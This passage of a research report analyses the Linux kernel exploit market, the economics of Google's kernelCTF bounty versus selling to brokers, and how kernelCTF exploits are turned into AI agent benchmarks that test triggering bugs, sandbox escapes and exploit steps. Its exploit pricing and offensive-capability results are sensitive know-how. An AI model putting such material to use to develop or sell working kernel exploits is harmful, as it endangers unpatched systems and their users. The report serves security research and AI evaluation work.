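| April 2026 | Crowdfense | Android, full chain, no action by the user | $5 million | Buyer's offer |
| May 2026 | Anonymous seller | Linux privilege escalation | $170,000 | Asking price |
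| June 2026 | Anonymous seller | Android privilege escalation | $50,000 | Asking price |

The Linux exploit has the higher of the two dark-web prices, although an Android exploit should be worth more. Either seller could be a fraud, and the description of the Linux exploit doesn't make clear whether the bug is in the kernel. Positive Technologies puts past broker prices for Android privilege escalation at $100,000 to $500,000, which is probably a better guide than the dark-web prices.

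The $5 million is for a full chain, a series of exploits that takes an attacker from outside the phone to full control of it. A kernel exploit is usually the last link. The attacker also needs a bug in an app that handles incoming messages, and often another to get out of that app's sandbox. Crowdfense said it priced partial chains proportionally in an earlier programme, but it didn't publish the proportions. The kernel exploit may account for a large share of the price. In 2014 Netragard offered a complete Flash attack on Windows for $215,000 and said in its catalogue that the sandbox escape alone had sold for $120,000.

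Brokers offer a much smaller premium for secrecy on a single desktop exploit than on a phone chain. TrendAI calculates that they offer 20 to 40 times Pwn2Own's prizes for a full phone chain. For Windows privilege escalation, Crowdfense offers $100,000, which is only 1.1 to 3.3 times the Pwn2Own prize. Crowdfense offers the same amount for Linux, 8% more than the $92,337 that Google pays for a reliable 0-day exploit on two targets without user namespaces. TrendAI competes with these brokers through ZDI, but readers can check its comparison against the published amounts.

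Documented sales are much rarer than offers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation by an unnamed author, tries to separate the two. It includes only one Linux sale, which the security researcher Charlie Miller described in a 2007 paper. Miller sold the exploit to a US government agency for $50,000. The agency had first offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and another agency had offered $10,000. The compilation lists it as a kernel exploit, but this still needs to be checked against Miller's paper. The range of offers is more informative than the final price because it shows how much a seller's income depended on finding the right buyer.

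Even this compilation mixes negotiations with sales. It lists a Windows privilege escalation exploit that Hacking Team supposedly bought for $95,000, after bargaining the price down from $150,000. Tsyrklevich found signs that the deal fell through. The emails about it stopped before testing began, and the broker kept offering the exploit, which was supposed to be exclusive. The compilation also counts a $200,000 pair of exploits as sold, although Hacking Team lost interest after learning the price.

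In the best-documented recent sales, Peter Williams, Trenchant's former general manager, admitted stealing eight exploit components from his employer and selling them to a Russian broker. Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026) identifies the broker as Operation Zero and says it paid him $1.3 million, an average of $162,500 per component. Prosecutors also said he sold them for up to $4 million, or up to $500,000 each. The difference may arise because his contracts included an initial payment and periodic payments for later support, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Neither account identifies what software the components attacked.

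The average is less than 1% of Operation Zero's advertised $20 million. This doesn't prove that the broker underpays, because a component is worth less than a chain, but CPO Magazine also mentions the suspicion that Operation Zero never meant to pay close to its maximum. An advertised price may be more useful as a sign of what the buyer lacks. The security commentator grugq made this argument in *Russian 0day thirst traps* about the $1.5 million Operation Zero offered for an exploit against the messaging app Signal, when Zerodium was offering up to $500,000.

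### When selling pays more than the bounty

A finder who cares only about money would compare what each route is likely to bring in. Let *P* be the chance of eventually winning the bounty, *R* the reward, and *V* the value of the reputation that comes with a public win. The bounty is then worth

*P* × *R* + *V*.

For a sale, let *M* be the agreed price, *a* the chance that the buyer accepts the exploit after testing, and *s* the share of the instalments that the seller can expect to receive before somebody patches the bug. Let *C* be the legal and moral cost of selling, in dollars. The sale is worth

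*a* × *s* × *M* − *C*.

The instalments matter less than one might expect. On Toropov's terms, if the bug has a probability *r* of surviving each month, the expected share is

*s* = 0.5 + 0.25*r* + 0.25*r*².

The rediscovery studies implied that outsiders disclose a bug within a month about 1%, 7% or 14% of the time, depending on the data. At those rates, the seller can expect 99%, 95% or 90% of the price, respectively. If AI tools raised the monthly risk of disclosure to 50%, the seller could expect 69%.

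Nobody publishes acceptance rates, so the rate used here, with the buyer accepting 80% of working exploits, is an assumption. So is the 95% of the price that sellers receive on average after acceptance. Together they mean that an attempted sale brings in an average of 76% of the agreed amount. The chances of winning the bounty are illustrative and come from the re-entry model. If bugs have a 20% chance of disappearing between slots, a fast exploit eventually wins 95% of the time and a slow one 36%. The table uses the rewards for a reliable 0-day on LTS and COS, and leaves out reputation and the cost of selling.

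| Exploit | Reward | Expected bounty | Sale price that pays equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, no user namespaces | $92,337 | $87,700 | $115,000 |
| Fast, needs user namespaces | $61,837 | $58,700 | $77,000 |
| Slow, no user namespaces | $92,337 | $33,200 | $44,000 |
| Slow, needs user namespaces | $61,837 | $22,300 | $29,000 |

At Crowdfense's full price of $100,000, only the fast exploit that avoids namespaces earns more from the bounty. But sellers may not get the full price. *Confirmed Historical Prices* claims that brokers have paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum prices, a rough figure because few sales are public. At $50,000, both fast exploits earn more from Google's bounty, and both slow ones earn more from the broker. At $30,000, only the slow exploit that needs namespaces earns more from the broker, by a few hundred dollars.

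Speed matters more here than namespaces do, so the slot rule could lead researchers to sell slow but dependable exploits to brokers, whose customers can usually wait.

A researcher can also try the bounty first and still sell after losing the race, because the initial form doesn't reveal the bug. At a price of $100,000, a researcher with a fast exploit would expect about $86,000 from racing once and selling after a loss, compared with $76,000 from selling immediately. For a slow exploit, racing first lowers the expected income from $76,000 to $64,000, because the race was unlikely to succeed and the bug might disappear in the meantime. A cautious broker might also refuse an exploit that has already run on Google's server, or pay less for it.

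Conscience and reputation can easily reverse the result. Every $10,000 of value that a researcher places on a public win, or on not arming an unknown government, raises the price a broker must pay by about $13,000. A researcher with a slow exploit that avoids namespaces would turn down Crowdfense's full price if they valued the two together at more than about $43,000. A student who wants a job in security could plausibly value them that highly, and so could a company that uses its wins as advertising.

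### Which bugs go to brokers

Researchers are most likely to sell bugs that work on phones instead of submitting them for the bounty. Suppose a researcher were certain to win on all three kernelCTF targets without user namespaces, for $113,337. On the same assumptions about acceptance and instalments, selling would pay more at any price above about $149,000. That is near the bottom of the $100,000 to $500,000 range that Positive Technologies gives for Android privilege escalation, and below the $200,000 minimum of Operation Zero's advertised range.

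Google's separate Android rewards can keep some of these bugs from brokers. In 2021, according to It's FOSS, a kernel exploit that also worked on Android could earn up to $250,000 more from Google. A researcher certain of getting both that maximum and the $113,337 would need a broker to pay about $478,000. Few researchers could count on the maximum, and if Google's 2026 overhaul has made the Android reward harder to get, brokers may now receive exploits that researchers would once have submitted to both Google programs.

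A phone exploit must usually start inside an app, and an attack through a web page starts inside the browser's sandbox. Both restrict which parts of the kernel the attacker's code can reach. Even a reliable exploit is useless there if the sandbox blocks access to the bug, but a bug in a basic function that sandboxed programs need can complete a chain. Buyers also want desktop exploits that work inside a sandbox. Ching earned his bonus for making a Windows exploit work inside the sandboxes of Chrome and Internet Explorer, and Hacking Team asked Toropov whether he had any exploits of this kind.

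Brokers also have reason to pay more for bugs that stay secret longer. Security Affairs reported in 2016 that Exodus, a US company that buys unpatched bugs, would make an initial payment and might then pay the finder every quarter for as long as the exploit stayed alive. If outsiders disclose 3.5% of bugs per quarter, as Ablon and Bogart's lifespan model implies, such a contract would bring an average of about 28 quarterly payments. At the 20.2% that Herr and colleagues found for Android, it would bring about four. Google's reward is the same in both cases. A researcher who believes nobody else will find a bug therefore gains far more by selling it, and the corpus most needs such bugs to show what remains hidden.

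Guessing a bug's lifespan has become harder. ForkLog attributes part of Zerodium's decline to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the life of exploits and increased the risk to brokers. AI-assisted searching should shorten exploits' lives further. A government that could match OpenAI's cost of about $1,279 per desktop exploit would have little reason to pay what a broker charges for one. Brokers may keep paying for reliable exploits that work on many distributions, but the price of an ordinary Linux exploit ought to fall. Fewer exploits would then be sold to brokers instead of submitted for the bounty, provided Google didn't cut its own rewards.

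A server bug that needs user namespaces has the weakest market. Android doesn't normally let apps create user namespaces, and browser sandboxes generally prevent web content from doing so, so such a bug can't complete the exploit chains that earn millions. Administrators can also block it without a patch by turning user namespaces off. Buyers have free substitutes too, because kernelCTF publishes exploits of this kind and many machines stay unpatched for weeks. A broker that advertises $100,000 for a Linux exploit might offer a fraction of that for a net/sched bug with these limits, while Google pays $61,837 if the exploit wins on two targets.

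Sales therefore probably remove few of the network bugs that dominate the corpus, but a larger share of the rarer bugs that work from a phone app. The corpus would look skewed towards server bugs even if researchers found both kinds equally often.

A Seoul National University team took $92,337 from Google for its Bad Epoll exploit, although in theory a broker should have wanted such a reliable exploit for a bug that might also affect phones. Bugs can therefore still reach the bounty program even when they might have sold for more elsewhere. This case doesn't refute the incentive argument, since a university team may care more about publishing than most, and nobody has shown that the exploit worked from an Android app.

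### What researchers have done

Toropov is the clearest case of a researcher who may have moved from reporting bugs to selling them. From 2011 he reported dozens of bugs to ZDI and a similar programme. His reports fell steeply towards the end of 2013, and he approached Hacking Team that October. Tsyrklevich suggests that the drop may mark when he began selling privately. Toropov charged $35,000 to $45,000 for a non-exclusive sale and about three times as much for exclusive rights, so he probably expected to sell each exploit several times. He couldn't do that with a bug he reported for a bounty, because publication would end further sales.

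His case also shows how little we can learn about researchers in general from a buyer's records. Many established exploit sellers dealt only with governments and refused to work with Hacking Team, so the emails are mostly about small suppliers. Adriel Desautels, who ran Netragard, said he struggled to obtain iPhone exploits because their developers often had buyers of their own. Those developers don't appear in the leak. Hacking Team looked at Android privilege escalation exploits from the French broker VUPEN but found them too expensive, and some weren't 0-days.

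Crowdfense once claimed in its own publicity to have paid researchers $4.5 million in two months, under a programme that offered $500,000 to $3 million for full chains. That total covers at most nine purchases if each payment was at least $500,000. The claim doesn't break the total down by type of bug. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* reported a budget of up to $30 million for Crowdfense's later programme, but that figure doesn't show what the broker bought or how much it spent.

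The best statement about motives on the bounty side comes from Eduardo Vela at Google, who said in an interview that some bug hunters want money, some want fame, and some just want to solve an interesting problem. Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations* excerpted the interview in 2022. Vela dealt with many bug hunters, but only those who chose to approach Google, and someone who sold every exploit to a broker would have had no reason to talk to him.

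Some people refuse to sell to brokers at any price, because they don't want to help a government spy on its critics or because they want their work to lead to a fix. Their bugs reach the bounty pool whatever brokers offer, which limits how much price differences can distort the corpus. Staff at an exploit company can't take its bugs to kernelCTF, and they risk prison if they sell them elsewhere. Williams sold tools that his employer reserved for the US government and selected allies. A US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods.

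Sanctions have closed one market to many lawful sellers. The US government sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates on 24 February 2026, as Baker McKenzie reported. Americans generally can't do business with anyone on the US sanctions list, and banks elsewhere are often wary of doing so. For researchers affected by these limits, *C* is now so large that Operation Zero's prices are irrelevant. Researchers in Russia are in a different position, especially if sanctions or banking restrictions make it hard for them to receive money from Google. The bugs they find may therefore be missing from the corpus even when kernelCTF's terms would otherwise have led them to submit.

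No public record shows how many Linux kernel bugs researchers have sold. Brokers don't publish their purchases, the court records in the Williams case concern theft, and Hacking Team mainly wanted exploits for browsers and office software. But brokers would have to buy many bugs to explain the shortage of phone bugs in the corpus. Only about ten of the roughly 130 kernelCTF bugs in the Openwall post were candidates for Android. If brokers had bought another ten of that kind and nothing else, the combined share would rise from 8% to 14%. They would have had to buy 110 for phone bugs to make up half of the combined total. Sales on that scale seem unlikely, so the shortage is probably due more to Google's choice of targets than to brokers.

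## From captured flag to published exploit to AI evaluation task

A researcher who takes a winning exploit to Google instead of a broker still has to publish it, which can take months for a new bug. The people who build tests for AI systems then select from the published exploits, which narrows the collection again.

### After the flag

A winning entry goes through these steps under the rules of Google:

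1. The researcher captures the flag. If the bug is unpatched, they also send the exploit's checksum and report the bug to the kernel's security team within seven days.
2. Once a patch is out, the researcher describes the bug to Google but leaves out the exploitation method. Google's public spreadsheet shows some of these details straight away.
3. Google publishes a CVE entry for the bug, or the researcher discloses it on the oss-sec mailing list.
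4. The researcher waits a recommended 30 days, which gives companies time to install the patch.
5. The researcher submits the exploit and its documentation to Google's public repository. Google pays only after merging them.

Researchers may publish before the 30 days are up, but they don't get paid any sooner. Publishing after the 30 days delays payment.

The 30-day wait mostly affects new bugs. If maintainers take three weeks to fix an unpatched bug and the CVE follows a week later, Google won't process the exploit until at least 58 days after the flag. A bug on the mitigation target may have been public for a year, in which case the wait is long over. The newest part of the corpus therefore likely contains too many 1-days until the 0-days from the same months are added.

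Each published entry has its own folder with the original archive, a description of the bug, a step-by-step account of the exploit, and source code for every kernel build it targets. Google also wants researchers to explain why an exploit needs user namespaces and, if possible, to state how often it works. Someone studying selection could collect much of this information without running the exploits.

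The published code is tidier than the code that captured the flag. Google's *kernelCTF exploit submission style guide*, still a draft, tells authors to delete unused code, explain their constants and rewrite anything generated by a tool such as Syzkaller. This makes the exploits better teaching material but removes clues about how people found the bugs. The original archive should preserve some of those clues. The guide also asks authors to label every deliberate pause with a comment, so it would be fairly easy to check whether LTS exploits, which compete to capture the flag first, pause less than mitigation exploits.

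Write-ups can also explain changes that are unclear from the kernel's own records. A speaker at the Linux Plumbers Conference showed a fix to nftables, asked why it was necessary, and pointed out that nobody had discussed it on the kernel's main mailing list. The speaker then turned to kernelCTF.

### Missing and late entries

The spreadsheet lists submissions and the repository holds finished entries, so comparing the two should show which winners are missing. Each folder's name gives the bug's CVE number and the targets. The comparison should account for two researchers having separate folders for one bug on different targets, and for submissions that earned nothing, which may have a row but no folder. It should also exclude rows less than about three months old, because their authors may still be waiting for a patch or a review.

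Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and the available totals don't show how many winners are missing. The 116 cases that Pu and colleagues collected amount to about four a month. At that pace there would have been nearly 150 by late July 2026, but the post on Openwall's mailing-list archive gave only about 130 exploited bugs. Either submissions slowed down or the two counts cover different things.

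Some indirect evidence suggests that the public record has gaps. Pu and colleagues wrote that exploit code and write-ups are public for "many" cases, which implies that some lack them. When they investigated the bugs that their AI system had never triggered, they included only the 13 with write-ups. They don't say how many they excluded, and some of the missing write-ups may only have been late.

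Google (2023) announced that it would ask for publication, hoping to give the community faster feedback. Most paid winning exploits probably become public eventually, because Google withholds the money until they do, and even the lowest COS reward, $10,500, is good pay for writing some documentation. Entries are more likely to stay unpublished when publication earns nothing, as with duplicates and lost races, or when an employer wants to keep a technique private. Publication may be late because maintainers are slow to fix a bug, reviewers ask for changes, or an author with a full-time job doesn't get round to the write-up for weeks.

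### Three tests built from the corpus

In 2026, three research groups published tests that used these exploits to evaluate AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands, read the results and try again. Two of the groups also used bugs from syzbot, a Google service that runs Syzkaller continuously and publishes the crashes it finds.

| Test | Kernel cases | What the agent gets | What it must do | Best result |
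|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-REPRO (February) | 100 of 116 from kernelCTF | The fix, its message and the source code | Trigger the bug | 56 of 100 in one run |
| ExploitGym (May) | 193 from kernelCTF and syzbot | The source code, a description and a program that triggers the bug, but not the fix | Capture a flag that needs full control | 22 of 193 |
| KEX-bench (September) | 25 tasks from 20 bugs, 16 of them from Google's repository | The source code, a description and the fix, with or without a sample program for the bug | Complete one step of an exploit | 14 of 25 without the program, 23 with it |

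The best result is 56% in both the first and last tests, but this is a coincidence, because triggering a bug and completing a step of an exploit are different tasks.

Pu and colleagues built the K-REPRO system for *Patch-to-PoC*. They don't say how many of the 16 cases they left out lacked a fix in the main kernel and how many wouldn't boot. A bug without a fix in the main kernel probably existed only in an older release line, so leaving such bugs out may have removed more COS and mitigation entries than LTS ones. The 16 exclusions can't have changed the overall result much, though. The agent's success rate would have been 48% if it had failed on all of them and 62% if it had triggered them all.

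Pu and colleagues also used different test targets from kernelCTF's. They rebuilt each kernel as it stood just before the fix, using syzbot's settings, which include a checker that reports memory errors as soon as they happen. Rerunning the failed cases raised the number of bugs triggered at least once from 56 to 64. In a separate run without the developers' messages about the fixes, the agent triggered only 39, so a good part of the original score depended on those messages.

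ExploitGym has 193 kernel cases, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many they started with or how many came from each source. They kept only cases in which the starting program actually triggered the bug. Such checks left only 185 of 403 candidates for their browser tasks. For kernelCTF cases, they had people and an AI agent cut each published exploit down to a short program that only triggers the bug, and they removed the exploitation details from the descriptions.

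Each agent then had two hours to escape a sandbox and read a flag. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 kernel cases and Claude Mythos Preview on 12, while no other model succeeded on more than one. The researchers repeated the successful runs with the standard kernel defences switched on, which are randomised memory addresses and a ban on user namespaces, and the totals fell to 8 and 3. The ban makes some bugs unreachable, so the drop doesn't measure only how well the models cope with defences. An unreleased OpenAI model has since produced 948 exploits for desktop Linux, so these counts are quickly becoming outdated.

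KEX-bench tests single steps, such as finding a secret kernel address or overwriting a particular piece of memory. Jang and colleagues don't report how many bugs they considered before choosing 20 for Linux. At least three of the 20 date from 2022, before kernelCTF began. For each bug, the researchers picked the steps that seemed most direct, stable and easy to check. This makes the tasks repeatable but favours the more orderly parts of an exploit.

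An AI agent was also asked to build tasks from the 16 bugs in Google's repository. People had built 20 tasks from these bugs, and the agent reproduced nine of them. It also found seven other steps that worked, but the test environment failed to build for one bug. An agent and a person can therefore turn the same exploits into noticeably different tests.

Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model performed best on Linux, and its scores of 14 and 23 each come from a single run. In five additional runs with the sample programs, a different agent using GPT-5.4 completed between 8 and 13 of the 25 tasks, so a gap of two or three tasks between models is weak evidence that one is better.

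Pu and colleagues used this corpus because they wanted bugs that somebody had exploited, whereas general CVE lists include bugs that may be impossible to trigger. The published exploits let them check what the agent had done, and the bugs' dates, from 2023 to 2025, let them look for effects of training data. Wang and colleagues could also use the kernel image, exact source version, build settings and file system that Google supplied. Without these, a researcher can spend days rebuilding a vulnerable machine before running an agent.

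### Do agents do better on bugs that people have exploited?

ExploitGym could help answer this question, because people have exploited every kernelCTF bug in it, while some of its syzbot bugs may be impossible to exploit. But Wang and colleagues report only a combined kernel result, so anywhere from none to all of GPT-5.5's 22 successes could be kernelCTF cases.

Their browser results are the closest comparison. In V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, agents succeeded more often on bugs that people reported than on bugs that ClusterFuzz, an automated testing system, found. Wang and colleagues think this is because people tend to report more serious bugs with a clearer route to an exploit. If so, agents might also do better on kernelCTF cases, but the researchers don't give the two success rates, and a browser differs from a kernel in many ways.

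K-REPRO's results suggest the opposite, at least for triggering bugs. Pu and colleagues also tested it on 85 bugs from syzbot, and it triggered 57, or 67%, compared with 56% for kernelCTF. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in eight. But a difference would make sense, because the syzbot set contains only bugs that Syzkaller had already triggered and could trigger again, while syzbot could have discovered only three of the 100 kernelCTF bugs. KernelCTF favours bugs that a person can exploit, which may be harder to trigger.

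Separate ExploitGym results for each source would be useful but not conclusive, because the agent's starting program comes from a working exploit in kernelCTF cases and from an automated tool in syzbot cases. A program cut down from a working exploit may trigger the bug in a more useful way, giving the agent a head start. A fairer test would use equally simple starting programs and the same kernel settings for both groups.

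### What a score leaves out about exploitability

An agent that called every bug exploitable would be right about every kernelCTF case, so a high score on these cases is no evidence that an agent can tell dangerous bugs from harmless ones. Defenders often need to make that distinction. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, counted 481 kernel CVEs from the first 24 days of July. A company deciding which to fix first would have to judge all 481, and nobody has publicly tried to exploit most of them.

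Wang and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early across the benchmark because they judged a bug impossible to exploit. That judgement is almost certainly wrong for a kernelCTF case, but it may be right for a syzbot case, where a good human analyst might also stop. ExploitGym counts stopping as a failure in both cases, even when the model is right that the bug can't be exploited.

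Testing that judgement would require bugs that nobody can exploit, and it's very hard to be sure that a bug can't be exploited. In one of ExploitGym's browser tasks, the starting program crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused an ordinary error message in the normal version. GPT-5.4 still turned the bug into a working exploit for the normal version, with the browser's main defences switched off, so it would have been wrong to label the bug harmless because of the error message. A practical alternative would be to have agents estimate how likely each bug is to be exploitable, and then check which ones people exploit over the following year.

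### Public exploits in the training data

Evaluators can use the corpus because its exploits are public, but this also means that a model may have been trained on the answers. Restricting internet access during the test, as Wang and colleagues and Pu and colleagues did, doesn't remove anything the model has already memorized. Keeping Google's repository out of the training data wouldn't be enough either, because authors also publish elsewhere. For example, Calif published an article on the packet-socket bug describing an exploit that Quang Le had already submitted to Google.

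Wang and colleagues argue that ExploitGym suffers less from this problem because many of its tasks have no widely available solution. That may be true of the syzbot cases, but the kernelCTF cases all come with a full exploit and a write-up. Wang and colleagues also had AI judges look for runs that reproduced a known public exploit. However, when people checked the judges on 58 runs, they looked at whether each run had used the intended bug, so a model that remembered the right exploit for that bug could have passed.

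Pu and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly by comparing bugs patched before and after their models' training data ended in September 2024. The models did about six percentage points better on the older bugs, but the plausible range, from 14 points worse to 26 points better, is too wide to settle the question. Grouping the bugs by patch date also weakens the test. Write-ups usually appear at least a month after the patch, so some of the older bugs would have had no public write-up for the models to memorise when the training data ended.

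In KEX-bench, Jang and colleagues change the secret addresses and values for every run, so a model can't pass by repeating an old answer, though it could still remember the method. They found only three bugs, across both Linux and Windows, that became public after the training cutoff of any model whose cutoff they knew. They rightly judged this too few to calculate a success rate.

Their results do show that a public exploit doesn't guarantee success. Pinto built an exploit for CVE-2024-26809 within three days of the patch, but no agent completed a task on that bug without a sample program. The published exploit for CVE-2023-4004 covers all three kernelCTF targets, yet all 11 combinations of agent and model failed on that bug even with a sample program. These tasks require one particular step that the public exploits may not take, so the failures don't rule out that remembering a public exploit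 helps elsewhere.

Recent entries could make better test cases. Once a bug has a patch and a row in the spreadsheet, evaluators know that somebody has exploited it, but the exploit may stay private for another month or more, so it is unlikely to be in a model's training data. At the programme's past rate of about four cases a month, evaluators would usually have only a handful of such bugs at a time, but new ones would keep arriving. Evaluators would have to keep any exploits the models produce private, since many machines would still lack the patch.

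### How the choice of bugs affects the success rate

K-REPRO's success rate depends heavily on the mix of bugs. Pu and colleagues tested 100 bugs, of which 24 are race bugs. In a single run, the stronger model triggered 29% of the race bugs and 64% of the others. Competition for slots may have reduced the number of race bugs in the corpus, but it hasn't kept them out.

K-REPRO's success also varied with the type of memory error. In 82 of the cases, the kernel uses memory after freeing it or frees the same memory twice, and K-REPRO triggered 51% of those. In another 16, the kernel reads or writes beyond the end of a piece of memory, and K-REPRO triggered 88% of those. The first group is large partly because such mistakes are common, but Google's rules may have added to it. Google pays for exploits against the mitigation target only if they defeat its defences, so a defence against the use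 of freed memory attracts exploits for that kind of bug.

The same agent could therefore score much higher or lower on another collection. Reweighting the results could partly correct for this, but only for kinds of bugs that the corpus contains in reasonable numbers.

The shortage of bugs outside the network code may matter less for this task. K-REPRO triggered 53% of the netfilter bugs, 56% in the rest of the network code, and 62% (10 of 16) elsewhere. The differences could easily be due to chance. The syzbot set covers more of the kernel, including file systems and memory management, and the agent did well there too. But many of the syzbot bugs are in code that an ordinary user can't reach, and triggering a bug is only the start of an exploit. Wang and colleagues don't break down their complete kernel exploits by component, so it's unclear whether a model that can exploit a network bug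 would do equally well with a file system bug.

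## Kernel bugs that attackers have been caught using

An AI system's score on kernelCTF bugs is a good guide to real danger only if attackers use similar bugs. The obvious record to check is the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, a list of flaws used in attacks, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA sets federal agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw. By June 2025 the catalogue had 1,360 entries, including flaws in mail servers and home routers.

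### The listings

*Kernel vulnerabilities*, a page from the IT firm Premiere PC, reproduces 13 of CISA's alerts for the Linux kernel, with deadlines between June 2024 and October 2026. It omits two bugs in the kernel's driver for USB audio devices, which CISA had listed by April 2025, according to CyberMaterial's *CISA Adds Critical Linux Kernel Flaws to KEV* (2025). Adding these brings the total to 15 listings. The page may well omit others, so the shares below could change if the full catalogue were counted.

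| Bug | Year listed | Component | Access needed | Attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-1086 | 2024 | nftables | Local user | Ransomware use only |
| CVE-2017-1000253 | 2024 | Program loading | Local user | Ransomware use only |
| CVE-2024-53150 and CVE-2024-53197 | 2025 | USB audio driver | Probably a malicious USB device | No |
| CVE-2025-38352 | 2025 | Not identified | Not stated | No |
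| CVE-2021-22555 | 2025 | Not identified | Local user with a user namespace | No |
| CVE-2018-14634 | 2026 | Program loading | Local user | No |
| CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") | 2026 | Encryption interface | Local user | No |
| CVE-2022-0492 | 2026 | Control groups, which limit a program's resources | Local user, often in a container | No |
| CVE-2022-0995 | 2026 | Not identified | Local user | No |
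| CVE-2026-53362 | 2026 | IPv6 networking | Local user | No |
| CVE-2025-39682 | 2026 | Encrypted connections (TLS) | Local user, possibly remote | No |
| CVE-2025-39964 | 2026 | Encryption interface | Local user | No |
| CVE-2026-53266 | 2026 | Packet filtering (ebtables) | Local user | No |
| CVE-2026-46300 | 2026 | Network encryption | A foothold on the machine | No |

CISA's entries have a field for ransomware use but none for the attacker's identity. The ransomware field can also be out of date. When CISA listed CVE-2024-1086, it hadn't reported any use of the bug in ransomware attacks, according to SC Media's *CISA adds Linux kernel flaw to KEV list*. Premiere PC's later copy of the entry lists the bug as used in ransomware attacks.

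The entries also don't show which bugs were 0-days, because CISA gives the date it listed each bug, not the date of the first attack. Five of the 15 have CVE numbers at least four years older than their listings. CISA added one of them, CVE-2018-14634, in 2026 (SC Media, *CISA adds critical Microsoft Office, Linux Kernel, and SmarterMail vulnerabilities*). It's more likely that somebody used it recently on a machine that nobody had updated, but an attacker could have used it as a 0-day in 2018 and escaped notice for eight years.

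Nine of the 15 listings date from 2026, whereas the kernelCTF cases with a published breakdown by component end in November 2025. Attackers may be using more kernel bugs, or CISA may be looking harder for them. The growing number of published exploits, some written with AI, could also be helping attackers.

### Network code and phone drivers

The comparison with the corpus is lopsided. Of the 100 kernelCTF bugs that Pu and colleagues tested, 84 were in network code.

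| Component | CISA listings | kernelCTF bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Network code, including packet filtering | 5 of 15 (33%) | 84 of 100 |
| Elsewhere in the kernel | 7 of 15 (47%) | 16 of 100 |
| Not identified in CISA's wording | 3 of 15 (20%) | None |

Even if all three unidentified bugs were in network code, network code would account for only 8 of the 15 listings, or 53%. If both collections drew on the same mix of bugs, a gap that wide would appear only about 1% of the time. The result depends somewhat on how one classifies the encryption interface, because programs reach it through a socket, much as they reach the network. If its two bugs count as network code, the maximum rises to 10 of 15, and chance could plausibly explain the gap.

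A search for Linux in CISA's catalogue misses some phone bugs. The catalogue lists Android, Arm, MediaTek, Qualcomm and Samsung as separate vendors, and a driver flaw in a phone chip is usually filed under the chip's maker. On 3 June 2025, for example, CISA added three graphics flaws in Qualcomm chips. The description of one mentions graphics drivers used in Chrome, so the faulty code may not all be in the kernel. Adding all three to the 15 would raise the share of driver and graphics bugs from 13% to 28%. Neither percentage is very reliable, because one day's additions can double the share.

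There are good reasons to expect spyware vendors and forensic firms to favour such drivers. A forensic firm has the phone and can plug a device into it, which suits the USB audio bugs, one of which arises when the kernel mishandles configuration data from an attached device. A spyware vendor has to get past a sandbox, which blocks much of the kernel but must let the program use the graphics driver to draw on the screen.

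Drivers also get less testing than their size warrants. They make up most of the kernel's code, but Bai, She and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that only 16.1% of 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs involved driver or sound code. Syzbot tests drivers on emulated devices, so it can miss bugs that appear only on real hardware. A company with many phones can look for those bugs. However, the 16.1% counts only fixed bugs, so it could be low because driver bugs take longer to get fixed.

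CISA's entries are consistent with this expectation, since they include five driver or graphics bugs, but they can't confirm it because they don't name buyers or users. Confirming it would require investigators' reports that tie particular bugs to particular companies, matched against Google's records of 0-days used in attacks. The evidence is much stronger for the other half of the contrast, a corpus made up mostly of network bugs on servers.

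### Bugs in both collections

At least one bug, CVE-2025-39682, has both a CISA listing and a kernelCTF reward claim. It is in the kernel's code for TLS, the standard method of encrypting internet connections. According to khoatran107's *CVE-2025-39682 exploit on kernelCTF mitigation instance*, two kernelCTF entries used the bug. khoatran107 wrote another exploit for the mitigation target after working on an earlier bug in the same code, and has published both.

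TechRadar's *Linux users beware* (2026) reported that CISA listed the TLS bug and two other kernel flaws on 18 September 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix them instead of the usual three weeks. The article treats a note by the Linux company Red Hat as confirmation that attackers were using all three, but in the quoted note Red Hat mentions only that public exploits exist. CISA's listings remain the main evidence of attacks, and they include no details of the attackers or victims.

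A shared CVE number also doesn't prove that attackers used the same exploit. An advisory from STAR Labs describes the bug as a way for an ordinary local user to gain root, which is what kernelCTF requires. TechRadar says an attacker without an account could read memory or crash the machine, and that Red Hat thinks remote attacks may be possible on some systems. If attackers used the bug remotely, the kernelCTF entries would be a poor guide to what they did.

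Two other bugs, CVE-2021-22600 and CVE-2022-0185, have confirmed bounty entries from before kernelCTF. In February 2022, Vela named them as submissions that were already fixed and public, and linked to a write-up of the second. Neither appears on Premiere PC's page, but the USB audio bugs don't either, so a bug's absence from the page isn't evidence that CISA never listed it. CISA's full catalogue would show whether and when it listed these two. If attackers used either bug after February 2022, they might have learned from Syzkaller's public reports, the patches or the write-up.

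Exploit code for CVE-2024-1086 was public months before CISA set its deadline of 20 June 2024, according to SC Media. The bug's connection to bounties is unclear. It is in nftables, which kernelCTF participants were searching heavily at the time, and Google's spreadsheet would show whether it won a reward.

One confirmed match in 15 listings is a minimum. Anyone could get a more complete count by checking the CVE numbers in Google's spreadsheet against CISA's catalogue, which is free to download. The match rate would still need careful interpretation, because publication can itself lead to attacks.

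### Finding a bug or reusing an exploit

In spring 2026, researchers at Theori and Xint published a write-up of a Linux kernel bug called Copy Fail, with a 732-byte program that gained root on distributions released since 2017. CISA added the bug to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities that same week, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Linux Root Access Bug CVE-2026-31431 to KEV* (2026). Kaspersky, a security company, had already found versions of the program in two other programming languages in public code repositories. Microsoft reported seeing preliminary testing and expected more attacks within days.

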